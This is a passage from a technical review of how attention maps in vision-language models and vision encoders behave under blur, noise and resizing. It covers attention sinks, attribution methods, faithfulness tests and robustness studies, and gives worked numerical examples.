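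| Weaker sink only | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The raw share of attention on the evidence does not change with degradation: it is 0.28 in both images. Excluding the sink, the share falls from 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 on the clean image to 0.28/0.70 = 0.40 on the degraded one.

The raw share shows how much weight the evidence receives, and so how strongly its content can enter the text token. That weight has not changed. The share without the sink shows whether the model still favours the evidence over the rest of the picture. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output comes almost entirely from the evidence and the other patches. The other patches now have 3.5 times as much weight as before, so they could drown out the evidence even though its own weight held steady. In a model like Gemma-4, where the sink contributes a lot to the output, leaving it out would be a mistake for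 either question.

*Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes that changing only a sink's score leaves the ratios among the other tokens unchanged. If only the sink had changed, the evidence would still have seven times the weight of each of the other patches, as it does in the third row. In the degraded image it has only twice as much, so something besides the sink changed. The raw share is misleading in the third row too, because it rises from 0.28 to 0.49 even though the ratios among the content patches stay the same.

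This reasoning holds within one head but can fail for an average over heads. Zhang and colleagues found that heads which put most of their image attention on sinks gave the target less than a uniform share, while other heads gave it 10 to 30 times the uniform share. Investigators should therefore remove the sinks from each head before averaging.

A vanishing image sink can also look like a shift towards the text. Suppose that, averaged over heads, 40% of all attention goes to the image: 24 percentage points to the sink, 11.2 to the evidence and 4.8 to the other patches. If the sink disappears under blur and its weight moves to the text sink, the image attention share falls from 40% to 16%, and the evidence share within the image rises from 28% to 70%, even though no patch with content has gained or lost any weight. Excluding both image and text sinks from the calculation avoids this error.

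Choosing suitable layers removes part of the problem without any editing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the target at layer 30, where the sinks were strongest, but was on the target in 80% of images at the best layer. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention in early and final layers collapses onto the same regions for every prompt, while attention in middle layers changes with the question. Relative attention should also help, because the sinks stay mostly the same when a generic prompt replaces the question.

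Deleting every token above an attention threshold is riskier. In InternVL3.5-2B, which has few sinks, 86% of the image tokens that received more than 100 times uniform attention were on the target itself, so deleting them would remove the evidence.

### Do sinks change under blur and noise?

Corrupting an image can create spikes, at least when the corruption is noise. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the ten models that form spikes on clean images and on copies with six common corruptions, using 200 questions for each pairing of model and corruption. In these 12,000 comparisons, corruption created a spike 3,152 times and removed one 476 times. The strongest Gaussian noise made spikes more common in every one of these models that did not already have them on nearly all images. The other fifteen models formed no spikes under noise.

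Spikes also moved between tokens. When a Qwen3-VL model with 4, 8 or 32 billion parameters had a spike both before and after corruption, the spike was on a different token in 85% to 100% of cases, compared with only 6% to 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Brightening the images for Qwen3-VL-32B barely changed the share of questions with a spike (41% before, 39% after), but 39 questions gained one and 43 lost one.

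This may be partly because of how spikes arise. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the language model already contains the block that produces the spike, but the image affects which token triggers it. That token is usually among the least similar to the rest of the image. Noise changes how similar the patches are to one another, so it could plausibly change which token triggers the spike.

These figures count spikes rather than attention weights, but the two are closely linked. In nine of the ten models, about 97% of runs with a spike also had an image token that received at least 30% of the image attention in some deep layer, compared with under 1% of runs without a spike. Noise therefore probably creates attention sinks as well. There seems to be no published measurement of how blur or noise changes the share of attention held by visual sinks, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.30 in the example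 is only an illustration.

An investigator should identify sinks separately in the clean and degraded runs. If the sink has moved, removing only the clean image's sink from both maps leaves the new one in the degraded map, where it will look like attention drawn to the wrong place. To keep the comparison fair, the investigator should remove every token that is a sink in either run from both maps. If one of those tokens lies in the evidence region for a question, that question needs separate treatment.

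### More tokens

Enlarging, cropping or padding an image can change the number of image tokens, and that alone changes several measures. The maximum entropy, for example, rises from 5.55 nats with 256 tokens to 6.93 with 1,024. Dividing by the maximum gives normalised entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{H}{\ln n}$$

This always runs from 0 to 1. For two maps with the same $n$, it changes nothing about which is more spread out.

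Normalised entropy puts maps with different token counts $n$ on the same scale, but its value still depends on $n$. The clean four-patch map (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) has an entropy $H$ of 0.94 and a normalised entropy of 0.68. If a larger input splits each patch into four and divides its weight equally among them, the entropy rises to 2.33 and the normalised entropy to 0.84. Attention seems to have spread, although it covers the same areas in the same proportions. If padding instead adds twelve blank patches that get no weight, the entropy stays at 0.94 but the normalised entropy falls to 0.34. For an enlarged image, it is safer to add up the weights of the smaller patches within each original patch. The difference $\ln n - H$ also works, because it is 0.45 both before and after the split.

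Individual weights shrink as tokens multiply, but this doesn't always mean that the evidence loses attention. Suppose one evidence token scores 5 points higher than every other token, before the softmax. Its weight is

$$\alpha_E=\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+n-1}$$

or 37% with 256 tokens. Padding the image to 1,024 tokens with blanks that score the same as the other tokens cuts this to 13%. That is attention dilution. If the image is enlarged instead, the evidence covers four tokens, and together they still get 37%. Dilution should therefore be a problem mainly when the extra tokens are irrelevant.

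Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, used 1,000 questions from five benchmarks to test the effect of enlarging images by factors of 1.5 to 6 or placing them unchanged on a larger white canvas. In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention maps for images where the answer had changed from right to wrong showed attention spreading over the blank areas. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often attention spreads this way or whether it caused the errors.

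Schild and de Melo's accuracy results suggest that dilution is not the main problem. Padding in both directions adds more tokens than padding in one, but it lowered accuracy by at most about 10%, compared with 5% to 18% for one direction. On questions that Pixtral-12B had originally answered correctly, its accuracy averaged 71% with a centred image padded in both directions and 52% with padding in one. They attribute the difference to unusual aspect ratios, which push the model's position encodings outside the range it learned. However, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 83% either way, and LLaVA-1.5 did better with one-directional padding (72% against 67%), though it is a poor test of dilution because its number of image tokens is fixed.

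When Schild and de Melo painted over everything irrelevant to the question in high-resolution images, all the models they tested became more accurate, so white space wasn't harmful in itself. The content of the other tokens therefore matters as well as their number.

Token counts also affect which tokens count as sinks when the cut-off is a multiple of the uniform share. Qwen3-VL-8B's sinks received 1,259 times the uniform share on V\* images, which have about 3,300 tokens, and 4,626 times on another set with about 12,200. Their share of in-image attention was almost the same, at 66% and 69%. A cut-off of 100 times the uniform share is 3% of the image attention with 3,300 tokens, but 39% with Gemma 3's 256 tokens, so a Gemma 3 token holding a third of the attention would not count as a sink. A report should therefore give the sinks' share of attention as well as the multiple.

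## Checking a map with gradients and occlusion

Even with the sinks removed, an attention map doesn't show which parts of the image the answer depended on. Gradients and occlusion give better evidence. Gradients estimate how the answer would change if something inside the model changed slightly, and occlusion measures how the answer changes when part of the image is hidden.

### How the methods work

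Attention rollout is the closest to raw attention. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the copy of itself that each token carries forward, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}_l=\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A}_l+I),\qquad R=\hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

The row of $R$ for the last token estimates how much of each image token's content reached it. The estimate assumes that content moves in proportion to the attention weights, regardless of the size of the value vectors, so a sink that receives weight in every layer keeps accumulating it.

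Grad-CAM starts from the activations of one layer, $h_{jk}$ for channel $k$ at position $j$, and a score $y$ for the answer, such as the log-probability of "42":

$$w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{jk}},\qquad M_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k h_{jk}\Big)$$

Each channel gets a single weight for the whole image, which assumes that the channel represents the same feature at every position. This assumption is more plausible in a convolutional classifier than in a language model that has already mixed information across tokens.

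Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient, and averaging the results over heads gives one map. But a gradient describes only small changes. Also, when the model is almost certain, the gradient of the answer's probability is close to zero even if the evidence is essential. Using the margin between two answers as $y$, the output being differentiated, avoids this second problem.

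Occlusion covers one patch at a time and reruns the model. The patch's score is the fall in the margin, $\delta_j=m(x)-m(x_{\setminus j})$. If hiding the bus number changes the probabilities of "42" and "47" from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.4 and the patch scores 1.8. But if the number also appears on the side of the bus, hiding either copy alone may change nothing. Random masking, as in the RISE method, covers many patches at once and scores each patch by the model's average confidence when that patch is visible.

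*AnswerMap* (2026) reverses the question and tests whether part of the image is enough by itself. It cuts the image into $K$ rows and $K$ columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains what the query describes. The score of a cell is the product of two "yes" probabilities:

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

A cell whose row scores 0.9 and whose column scores 0.8 gets 0.72, the product of the two. If two objects match the query, the map also gives high scores to the empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

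| Method | What it needs | Model runs per map |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | All attention weights | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention | Activations or attention weights, and gradients | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Occlusion, 8 by 8 grid | Answer probabilities | 65 |
| Random masking (RISE) | Answer probabilities | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Strip questions, 8 by 8 grid | Answer probabilities | 16 |

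Only the last three methods work on a commercial model that doesn't expose its weights, and only if its interface returns token probabilities. *AnswerMap* tested OpenAI's GPT-6-sol this way, using 16 calls for a single grid and 58 for a sharper map that combined several grids. Mapping 400 questions on an 8 by 8 grid, each with a clean and a degraded image, takes 52,000 calls by occlusion and 12,800 by strips. If the interface returns only text, an investigator can still cover patches and record whether the answer changes, but will miss probability shifts too small to change it.

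### Deleting what the map marks

A map is faithful if removing the regions it marks as important changes the answer. The deletion test removes patches from the most to the least important and tracks the answer's probability $f$. The insertion test adds them to a blank image in the same order. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, write the two scores as areas under these curves:

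$$\text{Del}=\int_0^1 f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)\,dk,\qquad \text{Ins}=\int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset\cup I_k,\,T)\,dk$$

Here $I_k$ is the top fraction $k$ of the patches, $I_\emptyset$ is the blank image and $T$ is the question. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

*AnswerMap* uses a simpler version with one deletion. It greys out the top eight of 64 cells and counts how many of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers change. The table gives the percentages for undamaged TextVQA and GQA images.

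| Source of the map | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Strip questions | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On GQA, deleting the most attended cells had less effect than deleting random ones. In three other models, strip questions beat occlusion by less than one point on TextVQA, so their main advantage there is that they need less computation.

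*AnswerMap* attributes the poor result of raw attention to sinks, so a map from selected heads with the sinks removed might do better. Some attention maps do pass the masking test. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that a specially trained model attended to lowered its accuracy on V\* by 47.3 points, while random masking lowered it by 6.1. Mann and colleagues found that masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points in three ordinary model families.

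The random control matters because an answer close to a tie can change after almost any edit. On POPE, deleting a random region reversed 1.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's "yes" answers about objects that were present, but 11.2% of its "yes" answers about absent objects. Degradation probably creates more near ties, so the random deletions have to cover the same questions at the same severity.

The test also fails when the model can answer from the text alone. Ky and colleagues point out that $f$ then stays at 1 throughout, which gives a perfect map the worst possible deletion score and a random map a perfect insertion score. Keeping only questions that the model fails with a blank image removes most of this problem. Ky and colleagues instead mask image patches and question words together and count only the joint effect. Rollout scored 0.101 on this measure, nearly the best of eight methods, while random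 maps scored 0.073. In the table above, however, rollout did little better than chance. The two studies mostly used different models, and the joint score also depends on how well a method ranks the words. A method's rank in one test is therefore weak evidence about how it will do in another.

Faithfulness may also vary from image to image. *AnswerMap* cites Song, Wang and colleagues' *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026) for this, and for a common pattern in which no single attended region is necessary. The two copies of the bus number would produce that pattern. Deleting regions cumulatively can detect this shared dependence, which deleting them one at a time would miss.

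### Masks on degraded images

A mask must replace the pixels it removes with something. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, notes that black squares make images unrealistic, while blur keeps the overall structure. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking lowers an image classifier's confidence partly because masked images look unnatural, so the drop overstates how much information was lost. A fixed fill colour also shows which pixels are missing, and the shape of the gap can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces this leak by filling gaps with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels.

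Degradations such as fog and blur make image patches more uniform, so the fill used for occlusion may also resemble what it covers. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that covering segments of an image with their own average colour hid less information from a classifier than covering them all with one solid colour. The problem grew as the segments became smaller and more uniform.

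If the pixel values in a patch of the clean image are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, a mid-grey mask (0.5) changes them by 0.2 on average. If fog compresses the values to between 0.5 and 0.6, the same mask changes them by only 0.05 on average. In a night photograph with values near 0.05, the mask changes them by about 0.45 and may become the brightest part of the picture.

Blurred fills have a similar weakness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) includes a Gaussian blur fill with $\sigma=5$ and a window of 11 pixels, which cuts the effective $\sigma$ to about 2.9. When blurs are applied in succession, the combined $\sigma$ is the square root of the sum of the squared $\sigma$ values. This fill therefore raises the $\sigma$ of a sharp patch from 0 to 2.9, but raises that of a patch already blurred with $\sigma=6$ only to $\sqrt{6^2+2.9^2}\approx6.7$. If the answer then stays the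 same, either the model did not use the region or the fill removed almost nothing from it.

Results on clean images don't show which fill to use on degraded ones. For strip questions on TextVQA, grey and blurred deletions changed almost the same share of answers (53.4% and 54.0%), but the patches they replaced were not foggy or blurred.

Masking the image before degrading it is better. The investigator removes the evidence from the clean image, ideally by painting in plausible background, and then applies the same degradation with the same random seed, so the filled area has the same haze or grain as its surroundings. The investigator should also record the average pixel change inside the mask, along with the result for a random region where the change is about as large.

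Researchers can also degrade only one region of a clean image. *Saliency-R1* (2026) added noise to either the foreground or the background. Compared with the base model, its trained model lost more accuracy when the foreground was noisy and less when the background was noisy. The Visual Sensitivity Index uses blur instead of noise. Such tests show which region the model relies on when the rest of the image is intact, which may differ from what it relies on when the whole image is blurred.

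Blocking attention avoids the need for fills. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) lowers selected heads' attention scores for the image tokens, or for those in one part of the image, without changing the pixels. Blocking the selected heads lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.125 more when the image contained the target than when it did not. For controls such as random sets of 200 or 400 heads, the difference was at most 0.025. The intervention is the same on clean and degraded images, but the model can still use information that has already moved to other tokens.

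### An audit on chest X-rays

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran three tests on models' heat maps for undamaged chest X-rays. The models included three versions of MedGemma-4B (the original and two fine-tuned ones), the specialist LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays served as positive controls, to confirm that the tests can detect a good map.

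- Attention had to overlap the radiologists' boxes more than it overlapped control boxes. For the original MedGemma, the overlap was 0.037 for the true boxes and 0.042 to 0.052 for boxes that were shifted, far away or of random size (637 cases).
- The map had to fall inside radiologists' pixel-level masks. No method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's map there (643 cases).
- Attention had to be highest on the patches that mattered most when Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of 256 patches, in a 16 by 16 grid, with grey. The rank correlation was −0.10 for the original MedGemma, −0.05 and −0.17 for the main fine-tuned versions, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL on a coarser grid.

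LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation (0.14), but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no causal effect for the model's attention to match. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model fails at least one test, while the classifiers pass.

On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive (0.05 to 0.06) rather than negative. Together, the results support the claim that attention does not track causal importance, but not that the two are reliably negatively correlated. The maps also average over all heads in layers 10 to 20, which can hide the signal from the few heads that locate anything.

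The positive controls are weaker than the verdict suggests. The peak of one classifier's map fell inside the mask in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more often than with shuffled maps. For one version of MedGemma, the peak of the gradient-weighted attention map fell inside the mask in 39.7% of cases, 17.1 points more often than with shuffled maps. In the insertion test, one classifier's map scored 0.024 higher than a random map, and the differences for the vision-language models were no larger. The classifiers' success is also based on the mask and insertion tests, not on a match between their maps and the effect of covering patches.

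A radiologist's box is a doubtful reference unless the model used its contents. In one dataset, CheXagent, a specialist model that does not expose this attention, depended far more on the box than on a random region of the same size. It showed no clear difference in another dataset.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, deal with this by editing the X-rays. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly and changed its answer when they edited the finding out of the box, but not when they edited the background. That left 1,880 cases across six models for direct yes/no answers.

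Even with this reference, none of the eleven existing methods Xiong and colleagues tested was reliable. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap of the eleven on one dataset (39%), but it included 99.9% of the true region and its precision was no higher than its overlap. A box around nearly the whole image would get the same result. Occlusion had a lower overlap there (22%), but the highest precision of the eleven on all three datasets (60%, 22% and 44%). Rollout's overlap was under 3% on each. Xiong and colleagues' own method, which hides whole anatomical regions such as a lung, reached an overlap of 54% on the first dataset. The method's list of regions came from that dataset, which may have helped, and on another dataset its advantage over occlusion was only about one point.

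### Causal tokens outside the target

Causal tracing applies a similar test to tokens inside the vision encoder. *Where To Look?* first used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. It adds noise to the image, uses activation patching to restore one token's clean state at one layer, and measures how much of the lost score returns:

$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patch}}-s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corr}}}$$

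Here $s_{\text{clean}}$, $s_{\text{corr}}$ and $s_{\text{patch}}$ are the scores for the clean image, the noisy image and the noisy image with one token restored. When $\Gamma$ is 1, restoring that token recovers all of the score lost to noise. Over 100 images, the correlation between $\Gamma$ and the token's overlap with the target box was 0.062. In six larger models, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.09 with noise from a diffusion process and from −0.02 to 0.05 with blur. The study describes the evidence from larger models as preliminary.

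The overlap measure makes the mismatch look larger than it is. Intersection over union divides the area that a patch and a box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. The study's main example of a mismatch is a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which could lie entirely inside its target. Measuring the fraction of each patch that falls inside the box would avoid this problem. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence that tokens outside the target can affect the answer. An investigator who restores only the tokens on the bus number could therefore miss some that help determine the answer.

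### Agreement with human gaze

A map can match where people look without showing what the model used. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people viewing 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in it was paying attention to. The study trained four small captioning models and correlated their attention maps with the viewers' gaze, using the average correlation between two viewers as the upper bound.

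Smoothing the maps raised the scores by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of this upper bound, without any change to the models. For scene descriptions, the average gaze map from the other 199 photographs scored 94%, higher than any of the four models, because people tend to look near the centre. The best model scored 89% with attention spread almost evenly over all 196 patches, and 54% after a correction for this central tendency. The four models ranked in the same order when each was given its best level of smoothing, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

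Attention may not be the best way to predict human gaze from a model. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the answers Qwen and Gemma gave matched human fixations better than maps from their attention layers did.

If blur spreads out a model's attention, the spread alone could raise the model's agreement with human gaze even as its answers get worse. People may also look at different parts of a photograph when it is blurred, so comparing a model's attention with human gaze on degraded images requires eye movements recorded on those images.

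## What degradation does to attention in the vision encoder

The vision encoders described earlier process the photograph without the question, so if blur changes their attention, the change affects every question about that photograph. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers that use the same design, the vision transformer. A classifier gives the whole image one label, such as "school bus", usually from an extra "class token" that collects information from the patches. CLIP and SigLIP, the encoders in many vision-language models, instead learn to match images with captions.

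### History: damaged patches in classifiers

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT, a vision transformer, with ResNet, a convolutional network. They trained both with the same settings, chose images that both classified correctly, and damaged some of the 196 patches in each image. For natural damage, they applied one of 15 common corruptions at the highest severity. For adversarial damage, they started with random noise and changed its pixels over up to 10,000 steps to make the correct label less likely. The table gives the percentage of these images that each model misclassified after the damage.

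| Damage | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted patches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted patches | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 corrupted patches | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| All 196 patches corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

The transformers were more robust to natural corruption but less robust to adversarial patches. A single adversarial patch covering about 0.5% of the image caused more errors in DeiT-small than severe corruption of the whole image did.

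Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. When corrupted patches covered the main object, DeiT attended to them less, and when they lay in the background, most of its attention stayed on the object. Adversarial patches drew attention to themselves, probably because the attacker's search can push a patch's key towards the other patches' queries, which natural corruption would do only by chance. Unlike the effect of snow or dirt on a lens, the attack also depends on alignment with the patch grid. An adversarial patch moved by one whole patch width still fooled DeiT-small in 8.4% of cases, but one moved by a single pixel did so in only 0.3%.

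The evidence about attention is stronger for adversarial patches than for naturally corrupted ones. Dividing the attention scores by a constant above 1 before the softmax, which stops any single patch from dominating, made DeiT harder to fool. MLP-Mixer, which uses patches but no attention, was about as hard to fool as ResNet50. For natural corruption, the evidence about attention consists of example maps made with attention rollout, because the gradient maps were too noisy to interpret. Rollout did little better than chance in *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, although that test used a different kind of model.

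### When no clean patch is left

The softmax explains why damage to part of an image can affect attention differently from damage to all of it. Suppose 196 patches have equal scores and so equal weights, and corruption lowers a patch's score by 2. If $k$ patches are corrupted, the clean ones together receive

$$\frac{196-k}{(196-k)+k\,e^{-2}}$$

When 160 of the 196 patches are corrupted, the 36 clean ones make up 18% of the image but get 62% of the attention. When all 196 are corrupted, every score falls by 2 and the attention weights are the same as before corruption, because subtracting the same number from every score does not change the softmax output.

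The error rates fit this account. As the corruption spread from 96 to 160 patches, DeiT-small's error rate rose by 14.7 points. Corrupting the last 36 patches added another 16.8 points, compared with 6.4 for ResNet50. DeiT-tiny's rate rose by 20.1 points at this last step and ResNet18's by 4.9. However, the clean patches could have helped DeiT without any shift in attention, because their content was intact. The partly corrupted images also have sharp borders that line up with the edges of DeiT's patches but cut across the areas covered by some of the ResNets' convolutions. This may have put the ResNets at an extra disadvantage until every patch was corrupted.

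Real degradation changes some scores more than others. Blur makes patches more alike, so it could narrow the score gap between the evidence and the rest. If one patch scores 3 points higher than the other 195, it gets 9.3% of the attention weight. If blur halves the gap, the patch gets 2.2%. Snow adds bright shapes that may score highly themselves. Shi, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, compared attention maps of an airplane under several corruptions. Ordinary self-attention roughly located the airplane in the clean image, but under severe snow it missed the airplane and highlighted the snow. This example shows that attention can move this way but not how often, because it is a single photograph and the models used a faster approximation of attention.

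Ignoring damaged patches also helps less with questions like the one about the bus number than with classification. A classifier can still recognise a dog when half of it is damaged, because many patches show parts of the dog. But if the damage covers the digits on the bus, the clean patches around them cannot supply the number.

### History: attention that rests on a few tokens

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) studied whole-image corruption in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*. They plotted each layer's attention as a 196 by 196 grid, with a row for each token attending and a column for each token attended to. In FAN, then one of the most robust vision transformers, the grids had a few bright vertical lines because nearly all tokens attended to the same few others, a pattern Guo and colleagues call token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise, the lines moved to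 different columns. Across ImageNet, attention in clean and corrupted images had very low cosine similarity.

They proposed two remedies, both of which change how the model is trained:

- **Token-aware average pooling (TAP)** mixes each token with averages of its neighbours before attention. A small predictor chooses how widely spaced the neighbours should be for each token.
- **The attention diversification loss (ADL)** penalises tokens for attending to the same places.

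For $N$ tokens in one layer, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\lVert\hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar A\rVert}$$

where $\hat A_i$ is token $i$'s row of attention weights with the very small ones set to zero, and $\bar A$ is the average row. If all rows are identical, the penalty is 1. If each of 196 tokens attends only to a different token, it is $1/\sqrt{196}$, or about 0.07.

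Using both remedies lowered FAN's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 46.1 to 43.7 (lower is better) and raised its accuracy on clean images from 83.9% to 84.3%. The gains depended heavily on the type of corruption, as these errors show:

| Corruption | FAN | With TAP | With ADL | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.1 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 33.9 |
| Pixelation | 53.3 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 46.8 |
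| Motion blur | 47.5 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| Defocus blur | 51.6 | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| Elastic warping | 61.6 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 62.1 |

Attention also became more stable, but this may not be why the errors fell. Averaging neighbouring tokens removes noise whatever happens to attention, which could explain part of TAP's gain but not ADL's, since ADL does no averaging. With ADL alone, each token attended mostly to itself, which it would do whether the image was clean or noisy. Similar attention maps on clean and degraded images are therefore weak evidence that a model still attends to the right place.

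Some of the overfocused tokens may be the high-norm outliers that register tokens are meant to absorb. If so, a line that moves under noise could be an attention sink changing position rather than attention leaving the object. Ngnawé and colleagues observed this kind of shift for spikes in language models.

### Attention entropy under blur and noise

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* measures the spread of attention directly. Despite its title, it uses common corruptions rather than adversarial images. The study fine-tuned separate copies of ViT-B/16, a Google classifier, on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur ($\sigma$ of 1, 2 or 4 pixels) or Gaussian noise at three severities. It then computed the entropy of each token's attention in every head and averaged the results within each layer. For both blur and noise, the difference in entropy between original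 and degraded images was negative in the early layers and positive in the later ones.

The direction of this change is uncertain because the study's text does not define the subtraction and is inconsistent about its sign. It describes the negative values in early layers as more concentrated attention on degraded images, which implies degraded minus original. But it also describes a high difference for blur as lower entropy on the blurred images, which implies original minus degraded.

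| Subtraction | Early layers, degraded image | Later layers, degraded image |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded minus original | More concentrated | More spread out |
| Original minus degraded | More spread out | More concentrated |

The reported difference seems somewhat more likely to be degraded minus original. Under blur, it was highest for the model without fine-tuning, and the study concludes that fine-tuning on blur may help a model focus on specific patches. That conclusion follows only if a high difference means that blur spreads attention out. But the original image comes first in the figure captions, which slightly favours original minus degraded. The evidence is too uncertain to cite either direction as a finding, but rerunning the measurement on the same public model would settle it.

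Blur and noise also differed in how fine-tuning changed attention. Under noise, the original model's entropy difference exceeded that of the fine-tuned models only around layers 2 to 5, and the gap shrank in later layers. Fine-tuning on noise still made the model more accurate on new noisy images, so greater accuracy did not require a large change in how spread out attention was in the later layers. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but blur-tuned models did hardly any better on noisy images. Guo and colleagues' remedies also helped far more with noise than with defocus blur, which is another reason not to treat "degradation" as having a single effect on attention.

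A change in attention entropy is easier to interpret alongside the entropy for clean images. A rise of 0.1 nats increases the effective number of tokens by about 10.5%, which is two more tokens if attention covers 20 but about 16 more if it covers 150. Entropy also has less room to rise in layers where attention is already widely spread. *DnA* (2026) reports that attention in a classifier of the same size, ViT-B, is spread out at first, sharpens in the early-to-middle layers and then spreads out again.

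### From classifiers to CLIP and SigLIP

All these encoders calculate attention the same way, so the softmax argument about clean patches also applies to CLIP and SigLIP wherever each patch can attend to the whole image. In Qwen2.5-VL's windowed layers, a patch's attention can shift only to clean patches in the same window. Gu and colleagues found that Swin, a classifier with windowed attention, was about as robust to adversarial patches as convolutional networks, and they suspect the windows were the reason.

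The size of an effect, or even its direction, may not carry over from one model to another, because training differs. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their very large training sets already contain such images. Encoders of the same general type can also differ. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions and found that the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. The same paper hypothesizes that SigLIP encoders with a fixed input size may lose fine detail more readily than Qwen2.5-VL.

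A recent audit shows how much these encoders can differ when an image contains a distraction. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models, including CLIP, versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks, SigLIP2 and BLIP2. They used three kinds of difficult image:

- objects with misleading words on them, such as a cat with the label "dog"
- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that ResNet-50 models consistently got wrong
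- generated pictures of animals, from prompts that a search had refined to cause errors, with details such as "a foggy day"

SigLIP2 was the most robust overall. The versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks scored about 34% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP, so their resistance did not extend to natural variation. In gradient-weighted attention maps, misleading words drew focus away from the object, most strongly in CLIP and less in SigLIP2 and BLIP2. In cluttered ImageNet-A photographs, CLIP's maps were diffuse, while SigLIP2's stayed closer to the main object.

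*Cure or Poison?* (2025) supports the result for CLIP. The deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder attended too much to regions with embedded text, while Qwen2.5-VL's encoder preserved the meaning of the image better.

These results are more relevant to snow and frost than to blur, because words on an object compete for attention, as snowflakes might, whereas blur only removes detail. The foggy pictures do not isolate the effect of fog, because the search selected prompts that caused errors and other details changed along with the weather. Jia and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not test blur or noise. SigLIP2 and CLIP differ in training data as well as design, so the audit cannot show which difference made SigLIP2 steadier.

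*Mint* (2025) tested CLIP more directly, under 15 common corruptions at five severities, but measured its final image vectors rather than its attention. The vectors became harder to tell apart as severity rose, and the variance between classes correlated very strongly with accuracy. This fits the content-loss account, since an encoder could attend to the same patches and still produce vectors that no longer distinguish a bus from a lorry. A change in attention could also be the cause, because the final vectors depend on both where the encoder attends and what the patches contain. *Where To Look?* found that the link between causal tokens and the target in CLIP was weak at every layer, though slightly stronger in later ones. However, the study measured each token's causal importance, which is different from the attention it receives, and left a comparison with SigLIP encoders to future work.

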